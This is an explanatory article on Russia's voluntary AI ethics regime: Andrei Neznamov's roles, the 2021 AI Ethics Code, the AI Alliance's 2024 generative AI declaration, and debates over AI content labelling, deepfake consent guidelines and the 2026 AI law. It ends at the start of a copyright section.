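# Andrei Neznamov on regulating generative AI in Russia, and the AI Alliance's declaration on responsible generative AI

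## Who Neznamov is and how Russia's voluntary AI rules work

Andrei Neznamov (also spelled Andrey) is a Russian lawyer who works for Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and chairs the commission that oversees Russia's voluntary code of ethics for artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written and spoken about how Russia should regulate generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video at a user's request.

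Russia had no general law on AI when that debate began. It still had none when *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) reviewed the attempts to pass one since 2016. Separate acts covered driverless vehicles, medical software and a few other fields. There was also a set of ethical documents that companies could choose to join. Neznamov heads the body that looks after the main document.

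### Neznamov's posts

Neznamov has a Ph.D. in law. He was editor-in-chief of a guide to AI ethics known as the White Paper, which lists him as chief operating officer of Sberbank's Human-Centered AI Center (Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues, 2025). Elsewhere, his English title at the same center is given as head, director or managing director. In 2025 he was also secretary general of the AI Alliance Network, a related international body, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025).

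In April 2026, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website still listed Neznamov as holding both the Sberbank post and the chairmanship. His two-year term as chairman, which began with the vote of July 2024, ended in July 2026. He can run for re-election any number of times, but it is unclear whether the signatories have re-elected or replaced him.

### The Alliance and Sberbank

AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance) is an association of Russian companies that develop AI. According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, its members in October 2021 included Sberbank, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the internet companies Yandex and VK, the telecoms operator MTS and a state fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund. The list may have changed since.

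The Alliance also takes part in making policy. When the government's framework for regulating AI and robotics expired at the end of 2024, the Alliance drafted a successor to run until 2030. Neznamov and colleagues report that the upper house of parliament and the digital ministry discussed the draft.

Sberbank has a strong position inside the Alliance. In July 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin was both first deputy chairman of the bank's management board and chairman of the Alliance's supervisory board (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions*, 2026). The ethics commission's executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, works at the same Sberbank center as Neznamov.

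The bank also builds and sells the kind of software the rules cover, including its assistant, GigaChat. Sberbank's researchers and two partner institutes found a way to detect when a model that is saving memory starts to lose the meaning of a conversation, and the team used the method to update GigaChat, according to Skoltech's *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models* (2026). In June 2026 Sberbank agreed to work with Innopolis University and the government of Tatarstan, a region on the Volga, on introducing generative AI, according to CNews' *Знания будущего* (2026) ("Knowledge of the Future"). A rule that made developers label all output, or pay for every text used in training, would raise Sberbank's own costs.

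Neznamov speaks as a legal scholar, as the elected head of an ethics body, and as an employee of a company with money at stake, sometimes in the same text. For example, the 2025 article appeared in an academic law journal, and its first page lists all three authors as working at Sberbank. It includes a favourable account of a code that Sberbank signed and whose commission Neznamov chairs. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but they do make his praise for light regulation weaker evidence than the same praise from somebody with nothing to gain.

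### The AI Ethics Code of 2021

In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for a code of AI ethics and stressed that businesses and professionals in the field should help shape it. Joining the code is voluntary, but the Alliance wrote it jointly with the Analytical Center under the Russian government and the Ministry of Economic Development. TASS reported that the Alliance's members signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, along with the state nuclear company Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom and several others.

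The Russian text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, has two parts. The first sets out principles under six headings, from protecting human rights to being honest about AI's capabilities and risks. The second explains how organisations join and who puts the principles into practice.

The AI Ethics Code (the Code) covers only civilian systems. It applies to ethical questions about creating and using AI that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not "currently" settle. "Currently" could mean 2021 or whenever the text is read. The second reading seems more natural, and on that reading the Code covers less each time parliament passes a law on AI. For example, a federal law of July 2023 requires websites to disclose that they use recommender systems, the programs that choose what a user sees next, so the Code would no longer cover that disclosure.

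Some clauses of the Code use the word "must", while others use only "it is recommended". Clause 2.5 recommends that developers and operators tell people in good faith that they are dealing with AI when human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, and that they let people end the interaction. Under clause 3.2, a human must always be responsible for the consequences of an AI system's work, but the clause defines "human" to include legal entities, so the responsible party may well be a company.

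Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko still cited that principle from the Code in a lecture in September 2026, two months after Russia got its AI law, according to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("Chernyshenko spoke about Russia's AI ethics code").

### Joining, and what the commission does

An organisation applies to join by writing to the commission, which signatories set up to put the Code into practice. The commission considers the application and enters the new member in a public register. The organisation then names an ethics officer, immediately if possible and otherwise within two months. The officer is responsible for the Code within the organisation and is the contact for outsiders. The organisation may also create an ethics board. Membership is open to more than software developers, because the Code's definition of an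 "AI actor" also includes customers, data suppliers, operators, foreign firms that serve people in Russia, and people who draft AI regulations.

The commission can admit members, create working groups, ask signatories for information, draft recommendations on regulation and take part in international work. It cannot fine anyone, and the Code contains no procedure for expelling a signatory. The Alliance provides the commission's secretariat.

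*From Principles to Practice* (Global Digital Forum, 2025) reports that six working groups did most of the detailed work in 2025. Three covered medicine, education and justice, and the others assessed AI's effects on people, collected good and bad practices, and examined how well signatories carry out the Code. The AI Alliance has since added a group on journalism. The groups' publications include guidelines on recommender systems, driverless transport and digital imitations (AI likenesses of people).

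A six-member group checks how well signatories carry out the Code, including whether they comply, and is the closest thing the Code has to an enforcement body. Neznamov is a member, listed under Sberbank, and an analyst from another organisation chairs the group. An employee of a leading signatory therefore helps to assess the signatories, which is common in self-regulation but would be unusual in a regulator.

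A second body now exists alongside the commission. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* page lists Neznamov as a member, along with most of the commission, several Orthodox priests, a mufti and a rabbi. The public can send the council moral questions about AI.

Ethics officers and other authorised representatives of the signatories elect the commission. In the latest election the Alliance has announced, on 26 July 2024, they re-elected Neznamov as chairman. The AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024) gives no vote totals and mentions no rival candidate, so it is hard to tell whether anyone ran against him. The new members included people from universities, Yandex, medical technology firms, the Skolkovo innovation foundation and the federal bar association. An official of the government's Analytical Center joined as an observer.

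At the same meeting Neznamov said that two years of work had brought more than 20 signing rounds and more than 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions. Speakers added that soft regulation had let the Russian industry grow quickly, especially compared with countries that have strict rules. The Alliance's report has no figures to support the comparison, and the speakers were addressing signatories.

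The number of signatories has grown in jumps. Pankova (2023), in *Conference Results on “National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation”*, reports that S. A. Zakharova, an official of the president's office, put it at more than 250 in October 2023. Another 423 organisations joined on 18 September 2024, at a ceremony described in the AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). That brought the total to 820, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* notice, so just over half of the signatories had joined that day. By the Global Digital Forum's count, the total had passed 900 before another 33 organisations from 22 countries joined in June 2025. By April 2026 the AI Alliance counted 1,294.

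Signing costs an organisation little, and the total says nothing about how many of the 1,294 have changed anything they do.

### Soft law, and how it can bind

Lawyers call such rules soft law, meaning written rules that parties accept voluntarily and that no court or regulator enforces. Neznamov and colleagues use the term for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and they describe the Code as non-binding too. They see the Code as one part of a "hybrid" approach that mixes statutes, ethical codes and technical standards.

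The Code is not binding, but staying out of it can still have consequences. Under clause 2.1, joining the Code and following it may count when an AI company receives support, or in other dealings with the company. For example, if a start-up that trains a model to read X-rays applies for a state grant without having signed the Code, the official handling the application could prefer a rival that has signed. The start-up would then lose the grant without having broken any law. If enough grant-givers did this, signing would be less voluntary in practice.

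The same clause extends to dealings between companies. A hospital chain could write the Code's principles into its contract with the start-up. Both had already signed the Code, but the contract would make its principles legally binding between them, so the hospital chain could sue for breach of contract if the start-up broke them.

Publicity adds a milder pressure. The register is public, and clause 2.6 lets signatories collect and publish the field's "worst practices" as well as its best, so a bank or a hospital has reason to dislike being listed among the worst.

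Clause 2.1 uses the word "may", so a grant-giver is free to ignore the Code. A developer has no obligation to follow it if they never sign it, never seek support and have no customers who care about it, which is true of most fraudsters. A person harmed by an AI system cannot sue under the Code and needs a statute or a contract to do so.

A voluntary rule can also become binding when the state takes it over. Zakharova told the October 2023 conference that the next stage after the Code would be certification of AI systems for safety, trust and ethics, partly voluntary and partly mandatory. In 2025, Neznamov and colleagues wrote that Russia still had no rules on mandatory certification, only a registered voluntary scheme that tests whether algorithms perform as advertised.

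### From ChatGPT to the AI law

The dates of the government's steps up to 2025 are those given by Neznamov and colleagues.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **September 2023:** a government session under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin favours a hybrid approach to regulation.
- **February 2024:** Putin revises the national AI strategy, which now covers large generative models.
- **March 2024:** the Alliance adopts its declaration on responsible generative AI.
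- **July 2024:** the Code's signatories re-elect Neznamov.
- **February 2025:** public discussion begins on a draft law on AI systems.
- **February 2026:** Putin creates a presidential commission on AI, separate from the ethics commission, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026).
- **April 2026:** a committee of the State Duma, the lower house, advises against a bill on mandatory AI labels, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026).
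- **May 2026:** lawyers debate the country's first AI bill in the press, as in Kommersant's *«Обучение ИИ на авторских текстах трудно назвать цитированием»* (2026) ("Training AI on authors' texts can hardly be called quotation").
- **July 2026:** Russia adopts its AI law.

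## What the 2024 declaration asks of developers and users

The AI Ethics Code predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general. In March 2024 the Alliance added a four-page document only on generative AI, the Declaration on the responsible development and use of services in the field of generative AI. It contains 14 recommendations to developers and nine to users.

### Origin and signatories

On 24 November 2023 Putin spoke at AI Journey, an international AI conference. According to ITMO University, which signed the declaration, the document was developed after a series of presidential orders that followed the conference.

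At the conference, Putin asked the government, the Alliance and the Russian Academy of Sciences to work out how scientists could get time on supercomputers, and called for at least ten times as much supercomputer capacity (Interfax, *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*). In January 2024 he told the government to provide for large generative models in key sectors of the economy (TASS, *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*). Neznamov and colleagues mention a further order, to clarify in law who is liable when AI causes harm. None of these accounts includes an order to write ethical rules, so the declaration may have come after the orders without carrying any of them out.

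The Alliance adopted the declaration on 13 March 2024, during an AI Day at the "Russia" exhibition. MTS AI, the AI company of the telecoms group MTS, lists nine organisations that adopted it. The three companies are MTS AI itself, Sber (Sberbank's brand name) and Yandex. The other six are universities and research institutes, namely HSE University, Skoltech, Innopolis University, MIPT, ITMO and ISP RAS.

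In May 2026 the Alliance's page for the *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI* gave the number of signatories as ten, while the Code had well over a thousand. Part of the gap exists because far more organisations use AI than build generative services. The figure of ten may also be out of date. The Alliance's page for a sister document, the *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them*, also gives ten, even though the Alliance has announced that more companies joined that one.

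### Neznamov's part in it

The declaration names no author, so it is unclear whether Neznamov wrote any of it. The White Paper of the same year credits him as compiler and editor-in-chief. MTS AI reports that its executive director, Dmitry Markov, signed the declaration for the company, but does not say who signed for Sber.

Neznamov could well have helped draft the declaration, since he already chaired the commission in March 2024 and the declaration spells out how the Code applies to generative AI, but this is a guess based on his job. He and his co-authors describe the Code in their 2025 article without mentioning the declaration, and no public comment by him on it has been found. The declaration is therefore best read as the Alliance's text and a commitment by Sberbank, and is weak evidence of Neznamov's own views.

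### Which services it covers

The declaration defines a generative AI service as a product that uses AI to create speech, text, images, sounds, video or other electronic messages at a user's request. The request can be text or something else, such as a photograph. The definition also covers tools that let developers build such products.

The definition covers a chatbot, an app that turns a selfie into a cartoon, and paid access to a model that other companies build into their own software. It doesn't cover a bank's credit-scoring model, because that model creates no content for a user. It probably also excludes a system that writes personalised adverts without anyone requesting them. According to the Alliance's page, the declaration applies only to civilian products.

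The declaration doesn't define "developer" or "user", and the two can overlap. A start-up that builds a homework helper on another company's language model is a user of the model and the developer of the homework helper, so both lists of recommendations seem to apply to it. Either company could reasonably expect the other to do the testing.

### The recommendations to developers

The recommendations have the form of commands ("test", "publish"), but the opening clauses describe them as advice and joining as voluntary.

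Before launch, developers should test the service thoroughly and set up a procedure for monitoring it. After launch, they should follow that procedure, use what they find to prevent more bad output, and improve the procedure. The declaration doesn't define "thoroughly", list dangers to test for, or set a level of failure at which a company should hold back the launch. A company could therefore say it had complied whether it tested for an afternoon or for six months.

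The declaration also recommends that developers create a team of experts from different fields to check the service's output regularly against moral norms and to check the service for security and resistance to hacking. A security engineer can demonstrate that a break-in works, but whether a picture is immoral is a matter of judgement, and the declaration gives no way to settle disagreements within the team. It also doesn't require any of the experts to come from outside the company. Separately, it recommends that developers respect the values and traditions of different peoples, cultures and religions, which can conflict.

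Developers should carefully analyse reports of bad output and take them into account when they next improve the service. They have no deadline, and they need not reply to the person who made a report or publish how many reports they receive.

The declaration advises developers to take "reasonable measures" so that all groups of users, including minors, can use the service safely. Developers choose the measures. An age check at sign-up, a stricter filter, or perhaps only a warning in the terms of use might qualify. The declaration also advises developers to make users aware that AI makes mistakes.

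The declaration's most concrete recommendation is that developers put online their terms of use, a link to the declaration, and an email address or form for reporting bad output. The terms should remind users not to create harmful material and give the developer's position on who owns the output and whether users may sell it. The declaration also recommends telling users that they are dealing with AI and labelling what it makes. A developer that chooses hidden labels should publish a tool for checking them.

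The declaration also advises developers to study the effects of generative AI across disciplines, exchange experience with other developers and write joint standards. It asks them to announce new features and, where it matters to users, the problems they have found. This request is the closest the declaration comes to a duty to report, and the developer decides which problems matter. Sber and Yandex both signed the declaration and sell AI assistants, so each has a commercial reason to keep its worst failures from the other.

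### The recommendations to users

Some of the advice gives users little to act on. Recommendation 7, for example, is to know that generative AI is only one of the tools they have.

The declaration asks users not to use a service to cause harm or break the law. If the service produces something bad anyway, they should tell the developer. They should also remember that the law already punishes people who spread unlawful information, even when AI created it. At work, they should know the limits that law and business practice place on generative AI, and explain clearly which limits apply in their field and organisation. The declaration doesn't specify whether they should explain this to colleagues, clients or both.

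The declaration also asks users to monitor how children use these services and to be aware of AI's limits as a source of information. In the answers on the AI Alliance's website, the ethics commission advises users to check anything that generative AI produces and to try to find the primary source.

Recommendation 4, the most specific, is that people should not use generative AI where a personal creative contribution is plainly expected, or where using it could mislead others. The examples are essays, exams and professional qualification tests. These are all meant to show what a person can do, so even a good AI-written essay defeats the purpose.

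The rule is harder to apply outside education. Wedding guests probably expect the best man to have written his own speech, but it is less clear that readers of a company newsletter expect the same. By using the word "plainly", the declaration leaves such cases to the user. The part about misleading others may apply more widely, since it would cover a columnist who publishes AI text under their own name to readers who assume a person wrote it. HSE University, one of the signatories, takes a related position in its own declaration on AI ethics, which says that AI should supplement natural intelligence and not replace it.

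Users do not normally sign the declaration, since the form for joining is meant for an organisation's authorised representative. The nine recommendations therefore reach ordinary people mainly if a developer posts the link and users open it.

### What "incorrect information" means

Seven of the 23 recommendations use the phrase "incorrect information" (*nekorrektnaya informatsiya*) without defining it, and no definition appears elsewhere in the text. The declaration asks developers to prevent such information, and users to avoid creating it on purpose and to report it when they come across it.

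The best clue to the phrase's meaning is in the first recommendation to users, which gives as examples information that contradicts the law and information that contradicts generally accepted moral norms. Falsehood is not among the examples, but it is part of the word's ordinary meaning. The declaration also tells developers to warn users about AI's mistakes, and MTS AI's summary describes the document as countering the spread of "unreliable information". So the phrase seems to cover information that is false, illegal or immoral, and the words "for example" leave room for other kinds.

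The wording is not consistent, though. The recommendation on handling reports refers to "incorrect and unlawful" information, as if these were separate things.

Three cases show how far the phrase stretches.

- **An invented court case.** A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it makes one up. The output is incorrect in the everyday sense. The lawyer did not create it on purpose, so they have done nothing wrong yet and should report it. If they put the case in a court filing without checking it, they have ignored the advice on responsible professional use.
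- **A true but unlawful statement.** A chatbot gives an accurate recipe for an illegal drug. Every word is true, but the recipe counts as incorrect if the law forbids spreading it. Making the model more accurate would make this output worse. The category also moves with the law: whenever parliament bans a new kind of speech, true statements of that kind become "incorrect" too.
- **A lawful satire that offends.** A user asks for a cartoon of a bishop counting money. Suppose that the cartoon breaks no law. It makes no factual claim that could be false, either. It is incorrect only if it breaches generally accepted moral norms, and people will disagree about that. One developer's experts might allow the cartoon and another's might block it, and both companies could say that they were following the declaration.

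These faults need different remedies. A developer can reduce invented cases by having the model check its answers against a legal database. For drug recipes, the developer needs a filter and some legal advice, and for satire, it has to make a decision about taste and free expression. If a company announced that it had halved the incorrect information its chatbot produced, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had become more truthful or had only stopped drawing satirical pictures.

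The phrase also blurs what users are liable for. The declaration asks developers to remind users of their responsibility for spreading *incorrect* information, but its matching recommendation to users refers to legal liability for spreading *unlawful* information, which is narrower. A user who reads only the developer's terms might conclude that they are legally liable for sharing anything false or in bad taste.

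### An example: launching an image generator

Suppose a company has signed the declaration and is about to launch a service that generates images from text. The table lists the main things the company should do, how much it may decide for itself, and what an outsider could check.

| What the company should do | What it decides for itself | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test the service before launch | What to test for, and which results are good enough | Only how the finished service behaves |
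| Monitor it and correct faults | The method, and which faults to correct first | Whether a request known to cause trouble still works |
| Set up a team of experts | Who is on it, and what they treat as immoral | Nothing, unless the company publishes the details |
| Make the service safe for minors | Which measures are "reasonable" | Visible measures, such as an age check |
| Tell users that it runs on AI | Whether this is already obvious | Whether there is a notice |
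| Label the pictures | Whether labels are reasonable and technically possible, and whether to hide them | Visible labels, and hidden ones if there is a checking tool |
| Publish terms, a contact address and a link to the declaration | The wording, and its position on rights in the pictures | All of it |
| Analyse reports of bad output | What to change as a result | Whether anyone replies |
| Announce new features and known problems | Which problems matter to users | Only what the company announces |

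The only row that an outsider can check completely also takes the least work. A company lawyer could write the terms and post the links in a day or two. More demanding work, such as testing and expert review, happens where outsiders can't see it. They can try the generator themselves, but neither a good picture nor a bad one proves whether the company ran its tests.

Suppose a user makes a realistic picture of a neighbour being arrested and posts it online, and the neighbour writes to the company's contact address. Under the declaration, the company should analyse the message and take it into account when it improves the service, but it need not answer the neighbour, block the user or help to get the picture removed. For any of that, the neighbour would have to rely on a law or on the company choosing to do more.

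### The dispute over enforcement

The declaration contains no penalties, audits or reporting duties, and assigns no body to check compliance, so a company that signs it and then does nothing faces no consequences under it. Any binding obligations it leads to fall mostly on users, because developers put rules of conduct into their terms of use, a contract they can enforce against their customers.

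The Code's complaint process fills a little of the gap. Anyone can report unethical use of AI through a form on the commission's website, and the AI Alliance promises to review the report and reply. The neighbour in the example could try that. But the commission cannot fine the company, and its compliance group's task covers the Code but does not mention the declaration.

The case for voluntary rules is that they come sooner and are easier to change. Vladimir Vasilyev, the rector of ITMO University, argued when the declaration came out that Russia should use recommendations to deal with pitfalls in advance instead of correcting mistakes later with bans. He linked this to keeping up the pace of AI development.

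The declaration was signed less than 16 weeks after Putin's appearance at AI Journey, while Russia's AI law took about 17 months from the start of public discussion to adoption. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a law has to settle who is liable and what the penalties are, and the declaration didn't have to.

There is less evidence that the declaration is easy to revise. It allows for additions and annexes aimed at particular groups, but the Alliance's page for it mentions none. When AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) became a concern, they were addressed in a separate manifesto instead. Kommersant's *На AI Journey подписали манифест о применении ИИ-агентов в разработке ПО* (2026) ("Manifesto on the use of AI agents in software development signed at AI Journey") reports that it was signed in November 2026. The manifesto makes people responsible for the work they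 delegate to an agent and affirms their right to stop it. The Global Digital Forum also lists separate declarations on technology exports and general-purpose robotics. Writing a new text each time is still faster than passing a law, but developers then have several documents to follow, none of which has an enforcement procedure as strong as a statute's.

Speed is useful only if companies act on the rules, and no known public evidence shows that any signatory changed its practice because of the declaration. The Alliance's page has no compliance reports. HSE University has its own declaration on AI ethics, but nothing shows that it came from the Alliance's document. A signatory could easily provide good evidence by publishing its terms of use from before and after March 2024, or by describing a launch it delayed because of its expert team's findings. An outsider could start by checking whether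 each signatory's generative AI service links to the declaration.

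## Labels, deepfakes and copyright

The declaration mentions labels in a few conditional phrases, has no rule on deepfakes, and covers only half of the copyright problem. Neznamov has worked with others on fuller texts about these subjects. He and 11 co-authors wrote the ethics commission's April 2024 guidelines on AI likenesses of people, *Этические рекомендации в области создания и использования цифровых имитаций* (Suragina, Mimoglyadova, Neznamov and colleagues, 2024) ("Ethical recommendations on creating and using digital imitations"). He also compiled and edited *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (AI Alliance, 2024). His 2025 article with two Sberbank colleagues touches on labels and training data.

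These texts are the best available evidence of Neznamov's position, though none is a personal statement and he may have said more in interviews. The White Paper contains 42 questions, each with an answer, recommendations and often comments from named experts. As editor, Neznamov shares responsibility for the answers, but the experts sometimes disagree with them. When the commission presented the White Paper at AI Journey in 2024, AI Alliance (2024) described it as a starting point for discussion, not a set of definitive answers.

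### Three ways to disclose AI

A developer can label AI-generated content with a notice in the service, a visible mark on each file, or a hidden mark that only software can read. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded street and sends it to a friend. The friend wouldn't see the notice in the service, but would see a visible mark on the picture unless the sender cropped it out.

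The White Paper's example of a hidden mark is a slight change to every seventh pixel. The mark doesn't spoil the picture, but a viewer needs a tool to detect it and a reason to suspect the picture.

Text is harder to mark because there are few ways to alter it without changing its meaning. The White Paper describes how the lyrics site Genius swapped some curly apostrophes for straight ones, so that the sequence spelled "red-handed" in Morse code. According to Genius's lawsuit, the same sequence then appeared on Google. Retyping the lyrics would have removed the sequence.

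### What the declaration and the White Paper recommend

The declaration advises developers to use notices and labels only where they are reasonable and justified for the kind of service, so a company that decides labels don't suit its service can follow this advice without labeling anything.

Question 4 of the White Paper is whether people should always know they are dealing with AI. The White Paper answers that disclosure is desirable but should not be universal. Developers should disclose AI when human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, as in the Code. They needn't do so in a navigation app, where users only care about the route, or in a smart speaker, where it is obvious. If a user asks, the answer should be honest. Denis Ozornin, product director of the voice assistant Alice, says that Alice warns users in text chats that it can make mistakes, but in speech it mentions the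 neural network only if asked.

The advice is not entirely consistent. Disclosure should be "explicit, clear and obvious", but the suggested places for it include the user agreement and privacy policy, which few people read. Health is surely a critical area of life, but the advice gives medical appointments as an example of a service where emphasising AI may be undesirable, because patients could lose trust and miss the benefits. A clinic could cite that passage to justify not telling patients that its receptionist is an AI.

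The White Paper also cites a 2024 Sberbank survey in which 62% of respondents trusted generative chatbots, but only 35% would entrust AI with improving mental and physical health. The editors conclude that disclosure matters most where trust is lowest, and that in areas such as customer service, whether to disclose usually depends on the company's goals and the context. This reasoning seems doubtful, because people who trust a chatbot are probably less likely to check its answers and so may need the notice more. In the same chapter, MIPT professor Konstantin Vorontsov argues for a stricter rule, under which a chatbot must warn people at the start that it is a machine without emotions, desires or intentions.

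Question 22 is about content, and the editors give no single answer to it, partly because people often use AI to touch up their own work. But they call it unethical to use generated text, images, audio or video without an explicit label if this could mislead people about its origin, especially when the origin matters.

This test is stricter than the declaration's. The declaration lets the developer consider what suits the service, while question 22 requires the person who uses the content to consider what the audience will believe. A developer could reasonably choose a hidden mark for the picture of the flooded street, but anyone who posted it where people might take it for a real flood would still have to label it openly.

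Under question 21, labels are "not essential" for artistic works unless the law requires them. A case in the same chapter shows a problem with this exception. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen refused a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards because he had generated his picture with a neural network. The picture was art, but its origin mattered a great deal because the contest was for photography.

In their 2025 article, Neznamov and colleagues write that marking will let people identify synthetic content and trace its origin. They add that regulators and industry experts want to raise trust and lower developers' legal and reputational risks. They don't take a position on whether the law should require marks.

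### Labels in Russian law

In November 2025 the State Duma had two bills before it on labelling AI video, according to the law firm KKMP. One would require labels on video that AI had created or altered, and the other would set penalties for leaving them out. In April 2026 a Duma committee advised against a mandatory labelling bill, probably the first of these.

The government's draft AI law also included a duty to label content when the digital ministry published it, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). By June that duty had been dropped, and developers and platforms would only have to give users a way to apply labels, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Experts told Business FM, in *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026) ("AI content labelling in Russia to become voluntary"), that the measure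 might leave room for self-regulation but would not by itself solve deepfakes and fraud.

Russia adopted the law, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). From 1 March 2027, when the labelling clause takes effect, platforms with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia will have to let people flag audio or visual material they made with AI. The platforms won't have to look for such material themselves, as Ekaterina Dashevskaya, a media specialist and rights advocate, explained in Izvestia's *Кнопка для нейросети* (2026) ("A button for the neural network").

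Such a flag depends on the honesty of the person who posts. If a platform attaches it to the post rather than the file, it will also disappear when somebody downloads the video and reposts it elsewhere. The declaration's label clause is wider in that it also covers text.

Less than a month after the law was adopted, a working group had drafted amendments to it and to the Civil Code. The amendments would require users of AI models to label the images, audio and video they generate, CNews reported on 18 August. The draft set no penalty for a missing label, according to Sostav's *Пользователей могут обязать маркировать созданный нейросетями контент* (2026) ("Users may have to label content made by neural networks").

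Andrei Svintsov, deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, objected to mandatory labels that month. He pointed out that even an ordinary photo filter uses a primitive AI model, so a duty to label would end with a label on everything. According to Govorit Moskva's *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026) ("Duma deputy calls the idea of labelling AI content pointless"), he said work was under way on the opposite approach, labelling material made without AI.

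Forgers would want that label too, so it would need proof behind it. In the White Paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that politicians and celebrities could provide it by signing their messages cryptographically, which would let anyone check that a message came from them.

Alexander Tokarenko, a member of an association of information security managers, objected that only law-abiding people would add labels. Everyone else would get a false sense of security, which he considered much worse than a false sense of danger. In Govorit Moskva's *Эксперт усомнился в эффективности обязательной маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026) ("Expert doubts the effectiveness of mandatory AI content labelling"), he was more open to marks that the AI system adds to everything it produces. The declaration already recommends something similar, but leaves the decision to the developer. A forger could also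 switch to a system that adds no marks.

RT reported that on 28 October Anton Nemkin, first deputy chairman of the Duma's committee on digital development, restated the platforms' duty and its March start date. It is unclear whether the August draft has moved forward since.

### The guidelines on digital imitations

The guidelines define a digital imitation as the result of using AI to copy a person's appearance, voice, manner of speaking or other distinctive traits. It can be a video, a hologram or a chatbot, and the person can be living, dead or invented. The term is much broader than "deepfake", which the guidelines describe as a realistic manipulation of sound, photographs or video. It also covers a chatbot that writes like somebody's dead grandmother. The guidelines use one broad term partly because the existing jumble of terms was believed to cause unfounded fears that could hold the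 technology back.

The general rule is consent, with exceptions.

- **Living people.** The person must agree explicitly and understand the purpose, the audience and the conditions of use.
- **Dead people, in public.** The person must have agreed while alive.
- **Dead people, in private.** Relatives and friends may make an imitation for themselves without such consent. The guidelines call this their own ethical choice.
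- **Historical and cultural figures.** Public imitations need no consent if they concern the part of the person's work that has public or cultural importance.

A developer may also turn a real person's likeness into a new character without asking permission, as long as nobody could identify the person and the character doesn't infringe their rights to their appearance and voice.

The exception for cultural figures could remove much of the protection the rule gives the dead. The guidelines mention that Konstantin Ernst, head of Russia's Channel One, was considering a version of *Seven Samurai* with digital copies of five Soviet actors. An actor who died decades ago could not have agreed to that, but the channel needs no consent if the actor counts as culturally significant, as nearly every film star arguably does. Families keep some protection, because developers should also avoid any use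 that a dead person's direct relatives would find unacceptable.

For living people, the requirement to explain the purpose addresses a real problem. The actress Alyona Andronova recorded 600 pages of text in 2019 to train a voice assistant at Tinkoff Bank. In 2022 she found an advert for pornography that used a synthetic version of her voice, and she sued the bank. She had agreed to the recording, but according to the guidelines only for internal use and for training the assistant. The guidelines also describe how the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected when studios wanted performers to consent to digital copies when hiring them, before anyone knew what the copies would be for. Such open-ended consent would probably not meet the commission's standard.

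Under the disclosure rule, the audience should be told "constantly and explicitly" that AI created an imitation for as long as it is on screen or speaking. A readable caption or a spoken notice would be enough. It is unethical to let viewers mistake the imitation's behaviour for that of a real person.

Some evidence suggests that viewers need this help. In 2025 MWS AI, part of MTS, showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them generated. More than 60% could not tell the fakes from the real ones, and 81% took one of the fakes for a genuine photograph, according to Bankovskoye Obozreniye's *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (2026) ("A 'regulatory axe' against fakes"). The test used still pictures, so it shows less about video.

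The guidelines limit the commission to questions such as privacy, consent and social context, and leave crimes to Russian law and cybersecurity. Their example of such a crime is a fake video from 2021 in which the banker Oleg Tinkov appeared to invite viewers to a site that collected their contact details for fraud. This division is sensible because the commission cannot investigate anyone. But it also means that the guidelines are aimed at people who want to behave well, and these people don't make the most harmful deepfakes.

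The March 2026 draft of the AI law included liability for deepfakes, according to www1.ru. Pepeliaev Group (2026) explains that the adopted version does not allocate liability in detail, so victims still have to rely on more general laws.

### An example: a video presenter

Suppose a bank asks a studio to make a video presenter modelled on a living actor. The studio has its own generative AI service and has signed the declaration. The presenter will explain savings accounts in clips on a large video platform.

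The declaration has no rule on the actor's consent. Under the guidelines, she must agree explicitly and know what the clips are for, who will see them and on what terms. If she agreed only to advertise savings accounts, the bank should ask her again before using the presenter to advertise loans.

The two documents also differ on what viewers should know. Under the declaration, the studio should tell its user about the AI, but that user is the bank, which already knows because it ordered the presenter. The studio should also label the clips where reasonable, but it could decide that a caption would distract from the product and use a hidden mark instead. Viewers would then see what looks like an actor talking to them.

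The guidelines rule this out. A caption would have to stay on screen for the whole clip, so a title card at the start would not be enough. The guidelines are less clear about watermarks. Their list of suitable labels includes a "digital watermark" and doesn't specify that people must be able to see it, but an invisible watermark would not inform anyone explicitly.

If the studio changes the face and voice until nobody can recognise the actor, it no longer needs her consent for the new character. The character must still carry a caption, because the guidelines also cover invented people.

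From March 2027 the platform, if it has enough users, will have to offer the bank a way to flag the clips, but the bank won't have to use it. The August draft would probably require the bank to label the clips, though without a penalty for failing to do so. Neither voluntary document gives the actor a right to compensation, so she would need to rely on her contract or a statute.

### Who owns what AI produces

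Copyright raises two separate questions when an illustrator finds that an image generator produces pictures much like hers. The first is who, if anyone, owns a picture that a user makes with the generator. The second is whether the developer was allowed to train the model on her drawings. A law could give the user full rights in the picture and still require the developer to get her permission before training the model on her drawings.

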